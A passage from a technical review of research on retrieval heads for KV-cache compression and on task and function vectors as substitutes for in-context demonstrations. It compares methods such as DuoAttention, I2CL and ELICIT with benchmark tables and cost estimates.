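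In the paper, Llama 3 8B handles 3.3 million tokens on a single graphics processor, 6.4 times as many as with full attention. Most of that increase came from storing numbers at lower precision. Halving the number of heads with a full cache can at best double the capacity, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 for the lower precision.

### How much DuoAttention owes to the earlier finding

Xiao and colleagues took the term "retrieval heads" from Wu and colleagues, along with the idea that a minority of heads handle long-range context, but they used a different method to find those heads. They count a head as a retrieval head if restricting its attention to the first and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. They argue that attention scores don't account for what the values contain or how deleting them affects the output. In their tests on Mistral 7B, gates trained on passkeys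 identified better heads than profiling attention on the same data. They adapted the gates from a technique for pruning image-recognition networks, and took the restriction to first and recent tokens, called streaming attention, from Xiao's earlier work.

Wu and colleagues found retrieval scores above 0.1 in about 5 percent of heads, which seemed to allow a drastic cut in the cache, but DuoAttention needed a full cache for 25 to 50 percent. Shared keys and values explain part of the difference. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so the whole set must be kept if any of the four needs it. If the 5 percent of heads were scattered at random, this would apply to about 19 percent of the sets, still far fewer than half.

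FastGen, a compression method from October 2023, had already assigned each head a caching rule to suit its attention pattern, six months before Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads. For DuoAttention, interpretability research provided a clearer reason to expect that two kinds of head would be enough, and a test resembling needle in a haystack to train on. Training then determined which heads belonged to each kind.

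### Other ways to divide the cache

Two related methods rely more directly on measuring attention. RazorAttention also sorts heads into retrieval heads and others, but it does so by profiling their attention. Xiao and colleagues say it does not speed up reading the prompt. HeadKV gives each head a score instead of sorting heads into two classes. According to *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), HeadKV scores heads in advance on examples that require retrieval and reasoning, then gives higher-scoring heads more memory.

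Most competing methods ignore each head's function. SnapKV, for example, gives every head equal memory and keeps the tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt. *LKV* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B with only 15 percent of the cache, where each method had to compress the text before the question was available.

| Method | How it divides memory among heads | LongBench average | Synthetic tasks, mostly retrieval |
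|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | No limit | 47.5 | 53.5 |
| LKV | A learned share for each head | 46.7 | 53.4 |
| Ada-SnapKV | Adjusts to each input within a layer | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| SnapKV | Equally | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PyramidKV | Less for later layers | 32.1 | 25.0 |
| DuoAttention | Everything or almost nothing | 31.0 | 17.8 |

DuoAttention came last, and did worst on the retrieval tasks that should suit it. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because the 15 percent memory budget is far below the 50 percent that its designers used for this kind of model. At 15 percent, many heads that need distant tokens fall below the cutoff and lose nearly all of those tokens.

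Zhou and colleagues' own method, which performed best, still gives each head a fixed share of memory. It learns the shares by training a compressed model to match the full one on varied tasks, without any retrieval score. When they combined these shares with SnapKV's way of choosing tokens, the average rose from 38.1 to 44.1. So heads differ greatly in how much memory they need, as the retrieval-head work implied, but a binary label learned from passkeys describes the differences poorly.

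Head-based methods did better in an earlier comparison. In *Cache Me If You Can*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured how little memory, totaled over the whole run, each method could use while keeping 90 percent of full performance. They also retrained DuoAttention's gates to predict ordinary long texts instead of copying passkeys. Their version, PruLong, beat DuoAttention on most tasks and needed 12 percent less memory than earlier methods on recall tasks. A modified PyramidKV, which ignores head roles, was best at learning from many demonstrations and at answering from retrieved documents.

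ChampionKV's rule looks like the opposite of DuoAttention's. It gives less memory to heads whose attention is concentrated on a few tokens, which can include a head that has found the sentence containing the answer. This makes sense if the question is already in the prompt, because the head needs only that sentence. If the question comes later, the head might need any sentence. On Llama 3.1 70B, ChampionKV outperformed SnapKV in most settings but had mixed results against Ada-KV, which also adjusts memory to each input.

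*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (2026) examines how much this difference matters. One method designed to work without the question, by estimating attention from future queries, still performed worse than keeping only the first and most recent tokens.

Other designs keep the whole cache but read less of it, which saves time but not memory. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) trained models to select which blocks of text to read for each query, and they matched full attention while skipping 75 percent of the text. Kimi K3.1 Pro's sparse layers work on a similar principle, without sorting heads into types.

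### Use in software

DuoAttention is available in KVPress, a library for compressing caches, and Zhou and colleagues used that version. Being in the library makes DuoAttention easy to test, but is weak evidence that anyone relies on it to serve users. Each model also needs its own trained gates. Zhou and colleagues found no official gates for Qwen3, a widely used family of open models, and had to approximate them.

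One engineering obstacle is that standard attention software requires all heads in a layer to hold the same number of tokens. DuoAttention avoids this problem by grouping the two kinds of head and giving each layer two caches, which is simpler than handling a different length for every head, as LKV must. Another obstacle is that PruLong was sensitive to the size of the chunks in which a server reads a long prompt.

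Newer papers on compression often cite head-based methods only as background. *Adaptive Mass-Segmented KV Compression for Long-Form Reasoning* (Yang and Shen, 2026), for example, cites DuoAttention, RazorAttention and HeadKV but does not list them among its comparison methods. The paper's method, built to work with the popular serving software vLLM, instead protects regions of the text within each head. In the released models discussed above, the large savings came from sharing keys and values between heads, as in Llama 3, or from replacing attention layers, as in Kimi K3.

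### Heads as a search tool

Retrieval heads can also improve accuracy, which is a separate use from saving memory. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argued that the original score rewards only word-for-word copying and could miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning. Their alternative measures how much attention the tokens of a question pay to the passages that answer it:

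QRscore = (1 / number of question tokens) × total attention from the question to the relevant passages

The new score was computed on 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the original score. Disabling the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the old set had much less effect, even though those heads had been selected using that test.

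Zhang and colleagues named these heads QRHeads. To use them, they split a long text into passages and had the model read it together with the question. They scored each passage by the attention it received from 16 or 32 of these heads, minus the attention it received when the question was just "N/A". The model then answered using only the top-scoring passages. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B at checking claims about whole books.

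| How the passages were chosen | Three passages | Five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Stella, a separate search model | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Attention from all heads | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Attention from QRHeads | 76.7 | 74.1 |

The model scored 63.9 with the entire book in the prompt. An ordinary search model also helps, so much of the improvement comes from shortening the text. Using chosen heads instead of all of them adds 5.7 points when the prompt contains three passages, but only 0.8 when it contains five. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored slightly lower with selected passages than with the whole book, 24.4 against 25.2.

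The same ranking can reorder search engine results. Across 11 standard collections, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.7 with QRHeads and 48.5 with all heads. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher when prompted to sort the documents (51.9) than with QRHeads (50.1), but prompting takes many more steps.

Others have since built on this work. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) starts from the top 16 QRHeads of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *HeadMem* (2026) uses the compressed keys of retrieval heads to index a long text for later questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the index takes 448 bytes per token, about 1/290 of the full cache.

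### Steering attention during generation

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses QRHeads to correct a model while it generates text. The researchers had tested Qwen3-8B on a task where it must follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, accuracy on single steps fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent, but the QRHeads usually still ranked the correct link among their top 5 percent. The model had found the right link but gave it too little attention overall.

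Before generating each new token, DySCO runs the lower half of the model to see which tokens the QRHeads attend to. It selects at most 8,192 of them and adds log β to their attention scores in every head, which multiplies their weight by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If the selected tokens hold 10 percent of a head's attention and β is 2, their share rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent.

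With texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a harder successor to LongBench, and by 3.5 points on two other tests. A control with random heads in place of QRHeads puts the gains in perspective:

| Qwen3-8B accuracy | Ordinary generation | DySCO with random heads | DySCO with QRHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
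| Path through links, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 20 | 33 |
| Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 63 | 66 |

Randomly chosen heads produced nearly half of the gain on LongBench v2 but almost none on the path task, so choosing the right heads clearly matters, though less in some tasks than one would conclude from the headline figures. DySCO needs no training, but it uses about 60 percent more computation for each generated token. This extra computation is a small part of the total when the prompt is long and the answer is short.

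### Training that targets retrieval heads

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used the original retrieval score to make training data. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer ordinary chat prompts twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answers, so no person or other model has to judge which answer is better. To test whether retrieval heads caused any improvement, they repeated the training with worse answers from other sources. The scores below are averages on HELMET, a broad test of long-context ability, at 128,000 tokens.

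| Source of the worse answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Same model without its retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Same model without an equal number of other heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Same model without randomly chosen heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |

Using a smaller model's answers instead would have produced about half of Llama's 2.28-point gain. The other half seems to depend on the retrieval heads, and a second set of chat data gave a similar result. Scores rose most for reordering passages, from 13.7 to 18.2, and for citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, which is still poor. In Qwen3, random heads worked slightly better than retrieval heads at this length.

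Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama 3.1, a few heads do most of the retrieval, so disabling them produces clearly worse answers to learn from. In Qwen3, other heads can partly compensate. The pattern held loosely across four models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. RetMask depends on interpretability more directly than DuoAttention does, because it uses Wu and colleagues' procedure to pick the heads.

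Researchers also use that score to examine design choices. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with fewer but wider heads retrieve better from long texts. Further tests suggested that the benefit came mainly from how the parts of the network outside attention adapted to long texts.

### Whether the same heads matter for every task

All these methods fix a list of heads in advance, but the heads that matter may change with the task. Wu and colleagues' data partly support this concern. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads took part in every retrieval they tested, but weaker retrieval heads responded only to certain words or contexts. The small overlap between the two rankings of Llama 3.1's heads also shows that a list depends on the test used to produce it. DuoAttention trains its gates on passkey retrieval, which requires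 exact copying. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, which this training may not preserve.

Yet fixed lists have transferred well when they came from realistic data. Ye and colleagues selected heads using questions answered from Wikipedia, then used the same heads for following links, searching conversations and checking claims about novels. LKV's shares, which are also fixed, preserved 98 percent of full performance across 16 tasks. In the same tests, the fixed learned shares raised SnapKV's score by six points, while letting the shares vary with each input, as Ada-KV does within a layer, raised it by one.

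The set of important tokens changes more from step to step. When Ye and colleagues selected the important tokens once at the start and kept boosting them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task was 23 percent, compared with 33 percent when they used the same heads to select again at every step. How much a wrong choice matters also depends on how the heads are used. DySCO keeps the whole text, so a token it overlooks at one step is still available at the next. A streaming head in DuoAttention deletes distant tokens and cannot recover them if a later question needs them.

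## Task vectors and function vectors in place of prompt examples

DuoAttention and competing methods reduce the memory needed to store a long prompt. Task vectors could go further. If one vector can hold a task, a model could read the demonstrations once, and every later prompt could leave them out. Three methods from 2024 tried this, and all of them build on the findings of Hendel, Todd and their colleagues, so interpretability research clearly contributed to them. It is less certain that a vector is better than other ways to avoid the memory and computation a long prompt requires.

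### I2CL: averaging the demonstrations

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, have the model read each demonstration separately. At the last token, their method (I2CL) records what the attention part and the feed-forward part of every layer add to the residual stream. It then averages these records over the demonstrations, which gives two vectors per layer, ā and m̄. When a new query arrives without demonstrations, the method changes each layer's update to

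rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (λᵃ ā + βᵃ a) + (λᵐ m̄ + βᵐ m)

where r is the residual stream, and a and m are what the layer computes from the query itself. With both λ at 0 and both β at 1, this is the ordinary model.

Gradient descent adjusts the four multipliers in each layer, starting from 0.1 for λ and 1 for β, until the model gives a high probability to the demonstrations' labels. Llama 2 7B has 128 of these multipliers, and training them takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The trained multipliers then work with other demonstrations of the same task.

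The stored vectors contain 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, as many as this model's KV cache holds for one token, so demonstrations of any length take up only one token's worth of memory.

Li and colleagues tested nine text-classification tasks, mostly with five demonstrations per class:

| Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 58.1 |
| Hendel's task vector | 66.2 |
| I2CL | 75.1 |
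| Demonstrations in the prompt | 76.4 |

One unusual task makes the last two rows look closer than they are. When the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, demonstrations scored 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing, and I2CL scored 73.8. On the other eight tasks, I2CL was 4.1 points behind on average. With Llama 3 8B the two were level. (The paper prints averages of about 81 percent for that model, but its scores for the nine tasks average 72.2 for both methods.)

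The averaged vector probably doesn't hold the whole task. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers gave the demonstrations random labels before averaging them, but the method failed when they trained the multipliers on random labels. The vector thus seems to convey the kind of text and the format, while the trained multipliers supply much of the link between inputs and labels, which makes I2CL partly a very small form of fine-tuning. The feed-forward outputs alone worked better than the attention outputs alone (70.3 percent against 67.0), although Todd and colleagues had found their function vectors in attention heads.

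I2CL can also improve accuracy when the demonstrations stay in the prompt. On eight of the tasks, the combination averaged 82.0 percent, compared with 75.2 for demonstrations alone. About 70 percent of that gain came from the subjective-sentence task.

### ELICIT: a library of tasks

I2CL requires someone to know which task a query belongs to. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) automated that choice in *ELICIT*. For each of 20 tasks, they made ten prompts with 16 demonstrations each and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They also tested the vectors at each layer on validation questions and recorded which layer worked best.

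A small separate language model compares each query with the 200 stored prompts. If the best match is close enough, ELICIT picks the layer most common among the ten closest entries and adds a stored task vector to the hidden state there at double strength. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. Doubling was a compromise, because stronger vectors raised accuracy on the tasks but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

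| Average accuracy on 20 tasks (%) | No demonstrations | ELICIT | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.6 | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 21.7 | 34.5 | 31.3 |

Wang and colleagues put the average gain over zero-shot prompting at 11.4 percent, while the differences in the table average 12.2 points. For the two larger models, the vectors produced between half and two-thirds of the gain from demonstrations. The prompts were also far shorter, with Mistral processing about 124 tokens per query instead of 2,161. The test was demanding because function vectors depend strongly on format, and the queries were formatted differently from the stored prompts.

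ELICIT beat real demonstrations in the two smaller models, Mamba and Pythia, but those baselines are weak. Mamba's prompts with 16 demonstrations averaged 1,942 tokens, close to the sequence length of about 2,000 tokens it was trained on, and demonstrations did not improve Pythia's performance.

A library with only math vectors raised Mistral's math score from 2.6 to 21.3 percent and left its scores in other subjects almost unchanged. Both math tests are multiple choice, one with five options and the other with up to ten, so guessing should get around 15 percent. A model that scores 2.6 percent is mostly failing to answer in the expected form. The vectors probably improved the form of Mistral's answers and did little for its mathematics.

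On five tasks that were not in the library, average accuracy rose by 3.4 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. But a poor match can lower accuracy, as it did when Llama's accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 72.0 to 63.4 percent. Adding ELICIT to a prompt that already contained demonstrations lowered the averages of the two larger models by 2 to 3 points, so the benefit reported in I2CL from combining vectors with demonstrations does not extend to every kind of vector.

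### Multimodal task vectors: more examples than the context holds

Demonstrations take many more tokens when they include images. Qwen-VL, an open model for text and images, uses 256 tokens per image and has a context of 8,192 tokens, so it can fit at most 32 images, even without any text. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) got around this limit by spreading the examples over many prompts.

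They ran the model 100 times, with four new examples each time (400 in total), and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then used 100 further examples, in the same format as the final test, to choose which heads to overwrite. They did this by trial and error, sampling sets of heads, replacing their outputs with the averages, and making the sets that gave better answers more likely to be sampled again. To answer a new query, the method replaces the chosen heads' outputs with their averages, and the prompt contains only the query.

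The table gives accuracy on two sets of questions about images. In VizWiz, blind people took the photographs and asked the questions. The questions in OK-VQA require knowledge from outside the image.

| Accuracy (%) | VizWiz, no examples | VizWiz, 8 examples | VizWiz, vector | OK-VQA, no examples | OK-VQA, 8 examples | OK-VQA, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 35.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
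| Idefics2 8B | 31.3 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5 8B | 28.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| MANTIS 8B | 36.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Three of the four models gained a lot on VizWiz, but on OK-VQA only VILA gained more than a point over eight examples. Choosing the heads in a separate step seems to matter, since an adapted version of Todd and colleagues' function vectors raised Qwen-VL's VizWiz score only from 35.2 to 36.4.

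This is the best case for a gain in ability, because the models could not have read 400 examples in one prompt. Longer contexts weaken that case, since 400 images at 256 tokens each take 102,400 tokens, about a tenth of Kimi K3's context. Huang and colleagues compared their vectors with prompts of at most eight examples, so their results do not show whether averaging 400 examples works as well as reading them all. A follow-up, *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), adapts the method for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a result can reveal about any one example.

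### Tasks that one vector cannot hold

The first studies of task vectors used short tasks such as naming capitals or forming plurals. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) built a much broader test from 3,096 tasks in a public set of instructions. They had large language models write at least 30 examples for each task. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 10, and its grades agreed closely with one person's on a sample of 50.

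A vector made from six demonstrations worked best in Llama 3 8B when inserted around layer 15 of 32, but even there the model's average grade for correctness was below 3. The vector worked about as well as demonstrations for single-step tasks, such as translating a sentence into French or turning it into a command, but failed at tasks with several parts. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with a vector only repeated the list in different orders, while the model with demonstrations labeled each item. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

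Tikhonov and colleagues then looked for the missing information, using the task of turning a description of a car into a structured record with its color, city and model. They compared inserting a single vector just before the answer with inserting a series of vectors during it. They took each vector in the series from one position in a demonstration's answer and inserted it when the language model reached the matching position in its own answer.

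| Average probability of the right token | No vector | One vector | One vector per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect. The model seems to work out each step from the demonstrations only when it reaches that step, so no single state contains the whole task. The series of vectors works, but the user must know the layout of the answer in advance.

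Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a reason for such limits, which is that an injected vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the originals. Their argument starts from the gradient-descent account of linear attention, in which a single demonstration (x\*, y\*) gives this prediction for a query x:

Wx = η (x\* · x) y\*

W maps every query to a multiple of y\*. A task that runs in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b", requires Wx = y and Wy = x for the same pair. Both results are multiples of y\*, so x and y must lie on one line, and y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that one such demonstration can handle are copying and reversing a vector's sign.

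Dong and colleagues checked this prediction in Llama 7B with ten demonstrations:

| Accuracy (%) | One direction, demonstrations | One direction, vector | Both directions, demonstrations | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| Present tense to gerund | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |

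With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter in the case task but failed to select the correct case. The two exceptions were copying, which reached 98 percent, and antonyms, which reached 73 percent. The theory allows both, if an antonym is treated as the same vector with its sign reversed.

The derivation can't be literally true of a large model. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, the model couldn't name different capitals for different countries either, but models do that well with task vectors. The rest of the network must compute much of the answer, as Wessel found for symbolic patterns. Still, the theory predicted a failure that nobody had noticed, and the experiment confirmed it.

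Task vectors also often fail at functional regression, where the prompt gives numerical inputs and outputs and the model has to predict the next output. One proposed remedy is to take a weighted sum of the outputs of all attention heads, using weights learned by gradient descent. Another remedy, from Dong and colleagues, injects a different vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. With four demonstrations in the prompt, this raised Llama 13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 67.2 to 72.5 percent. However, each vector came from a separate prompt with ten demonstrations, so the method used far more examples than the prompt it was compared with.

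### Better extraction in 2026

Todd and colleagues' procedure for finding the heads for a function vector is slow because it runs the model separately for each head and each prompt. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a technique that traces an answer backward through the network and scores every head in one pass. This raised the speed on Llama 3.1 8B from 1.6 to 1,308 prompts per minute, and the average speedup across three models was about 500 times. The vectors came from written instructions, such as "Find the antonym", rather than demonstrations.

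The new selection of heads also raised accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points when a single set of heads had to serve every task. When each task had its own set, the older procedure did about as well. Pham and colleagues gained up to 15.6 more points by putting each head's average output back where it came from, instead of summing the outputs and adding the sum at one layer. This also removes the need to search for the best layer.

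An example from the paper suggests that the new vector still misses much of the task. Pham and colleagues used their vector for English-to-Spanish translation on the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park." The model replied "Me too!" and went on in Spanish to ask whether the reader liked Yellowstone. With the older vector, the model had produced only English, so the new one changed the language but didn't get the model to translate the sentence.

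In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) fine-tuned an extracted function vector on about 20 word pairs, which made it better than the original at completing pairs with the same relation. Like I2CL, this method uses interpretability to find a starting point and ordinary training to improve it.

### The price of 50 demonstrations

Developers who send the same demonstrations with every query can already save money more simply through prompt caching. The server stores the keys and values for the start of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin with exactly the same text. The model still attends to every demonstration, so its answers stay the same.

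Token counts from the ELICIT tests on Mistral allow an estimate of the saving. In those tests, 16 demonstrations took about 2,040 tokens, so 50 would take about 6,400, and each query took about 120. For illustration, suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. The totals exclude the cost of the model's answers and of occasionally processing tokens at full price to fill the cache.

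| Input cost of a million queries | Tokens at full price, per query | Tokens from the cache, per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, no caching | 6,520 | 0 | $19,560 |
| Demonstrations, cached | 120 | 6,400 | $2,280 |
| Vector | 120 | 0 | $360 |

Caching saves $17,280 without changing any answers. A vector would save another $1,920, but it would reduce accuracy. If the gap were the 9.3 points between ELICIT and 16 demonstrations on Mistral, the developer would get 93,000 more wrong answers per million queries and save about two cents for each. With I2CL's average gap of 1.3 points on Llama 2, the saving would be about 15 cents per extra error, which is still too little for most businesses to accept.

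Vectors look better than caching when a model serves many tasks that are each used occasionally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 6,400 tokens takes 0.84 gigabytes, so caching prompts of that length for a thousand tasks would take 840 gigabytes. I2CL's vectors for the same tasks would take about half a gigabyte. Caching also helps little when each query has its own demonstrations, because the prompts no longer begin with the same text.

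### Adapters as a rival

Fine-tuning can also remove the need for demonstrations in the prompt. The usual light method is LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. Li and colleagues compared I2CL with LoRA and two other light forms of fine-tuning, using the same few demonstrations for each.

| Llama 2 7B, nine tasks | Numbers trained | Average accuracy (%) |
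|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning (learned vectors in place of prompt tokens) | 4,100 | 54.9 |
| IA3 (learned rescaling inside each layer) | 262,000 | 73.0 |
| LoRA | 4.2 million | 73.2 |
| I2CL | 128 | 75.1 |

With so little data, having fewer parameters to train helps. The two-point lead is less certain than it looks, because LoRA's results varied widely between runs and its learning rate was the same for every task. I2CL is also sensitive to how much random noise it adds to the residual stream during training. It normally adds a little, and ten times as much lowered its accuracy to 40.5 percent.

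Fine-tuning clearly outperforms vectors once there are hundreds of examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL on as many VizWiz examples as their vector had used, and it scored 62.0 percent, compared with 45.6 for the vector. The fine-tuned model's score on OK-VQA, which it had not trained on, fell from 58.6 to 25.1. They count this drop in favor of vectors, but a developer can switch off a LoRA adapter for other tasks. An adapter of the size in the table takes about 8 megabytes, which is about 16 times as much as I2CL's vectors but only a hundredth as much as the cached demonstrations.

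### Who can inject a vector

To use any of these vectors, a person has to read and change a model's activations while it runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge, as do Huang and colleagues, that this rules out commercial models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, whose users can only send prompts and receive answers. Only the companies that own those models and people who run open-weight models themselves can therefore use the vectors.

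Even for open models, standard software supports prompt caching and LoRA adapters better than task vectors. The serving program vLLM caches shared prompts and can apply a different LoRA adapter to each request. Injecting task vectors usually requires custom code, and a server that processes several queries together would have to insert a different vector for each one, often at different layers. Llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, has the closest equivalent in common use, an option that adds a saved vector to chosen layers. People use it mainly to change a model's tone or style. No product is publicly known to turn its users' demonstrations into task vectors.

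## Choosing, weighting and ordering the examples in a prompt

Anyone can change the examples in a prompt, whereas few people can inject a vector into a model. If researchers knew how a model combines its examples, they might be able to say which ones to choose and where to put them. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the same demonstrations moved accuracy from near the best known to near chance. People discovered this by trial and error, which has so far improved prompts far more than interpretability has.

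### How the examples add up

Todd and colleagues averaged their function vectors over many prompts, which hides what each example contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector from each prompt separately, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To isolate example i, they let the final token attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then fitted

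v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the function vector of the whole prompt and each w is a weight. The sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. Added to prompts without examples, it also produced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

Each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch, so the weights alone can't show whether a model attends more to clear examples. The researchers therefore measured how much attention the function-vector heads gave to each example. On ordinary tasks, such as naming capitals, later examples received more. The researchers then built prompts in which about two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule. When the task was to put verbs into the past tense and the prompt had ten examples, the three clear ones received 61 percent of the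 attention, or about 20 percent each, compared with less than 6 percent for each ambiguous one.

When the researchers blocked information from passing between the examples, the three clear ones received only 32 percent, close to their share of the total number. In this task, the preference for clear examples came mostly from processing each example in the context of earlier ones.

### A prompt with one ambiguous example

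Take the prompt "walk → walked, put → put, sing → sang, go →". The second example fits the past tense, but it also fits the rule "copy the word". Suppose the other two contribute a pure past-tense vector p, and "put → put" contributes half of p and half of a copying vector c. With equal weights, the sum is

⅓p + ⅓(½p + ½c) + ⅓p = 0.83p + 0.17c

If each clear example has 3.6 times the weight of the ambiguous one, roughly the ratio in the past-tense experiment, the weights become 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44. The sum is then 0.94p + 0.06c, so the model's own weighting removes almost two-thirds of the copying part. The writer can remove the rest by replacing "put → put" with "take → took".

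This suggests choosing examples that fit only the intended rule, and not worrying much about one unclear example among several good ones. In a short prompt, it may also help to put the clearest example last, where attention tends to be highest. With ten examples, attention was less skewed toward late positions.

There is little evidence for any of this advice yet. Wang and colleagues studied simple word tasks and did not test whether rewriting prompts in this way raises accuracy. Someone could also recommend clear examples without studying a model's activations.

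### Label words as anchors

An earlier team did turn its observations into methods. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Lean Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied text classification in GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J. (Entang Wang led the 2026 study.) Their prompts contained examples such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". Information about each example seemed to collect at its label word, here "Positive", in the early layers, and the final position then seemed to use information from the label words in later layers.

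The researchers tested the first step by stopping label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, which changed many of the model's answers. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect. In the later layers, the label that received more attention tended to be the model's answer.

This suggested adjusting the attention directly:

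new attention to label i = exp(βᵢ) × old attention to label i

Each head has its own values of β, which gradient descent sets using four extra labeled examples per class. The prompt keeps one example per class. For comparison, the researchers put the extra examples in the prompt instead, though only three per class fit for news topics.

| GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | Film reviews | Question types | News topics | Emotions | Average |
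|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five examples per class | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One example per class, re-weighted | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

The average rose by 16.7 points, but more than 80 percent of that gain came from film reviews and emotions. On emotions, the ordinary prompt scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four labels, so the model must have strongly favored wrong labels. Multiplying the attention to each label is a natural way to correct such a bias. Other methods correct it by adjusting the output probabilities, which doesn't require access to the model's internals, but re-weighting was compared only with ordinary prompts. Like I2CL, re-weighting is partly a small form of training.

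The second method saved time by keeping only the hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". It made the models 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. Average accuracy fell from 56.8 to 55.6 percent in GPT-J and from 51.9 to 45.0 percent in GPT2-XL. Keeping the same number of random words instead of the labels reduced GPT-J's accuracy to 31.5 percent, so the label words seem to hold much of the information the model needs. Prompt caching now avoids much of the same computation.

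Wang and colleagues also found that the model tended to confuse labels with similar attention keys, such as "Description" and "Entity". A prompt writer could respond by choosing more distinct label words, but the researchers used the finding only to explain errors.

### Combining instructions with examples

Most prompts contain an instruction as well as examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd's procedure to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". When prompts had no examples, the resulting vectors raised the best models' accuracy on about 50 simple tasks from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

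The models used largely different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the instruction and demonstration vectors together generally worked better than adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In some cases, however, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from the greater strength of the intervention rather than from additional information.

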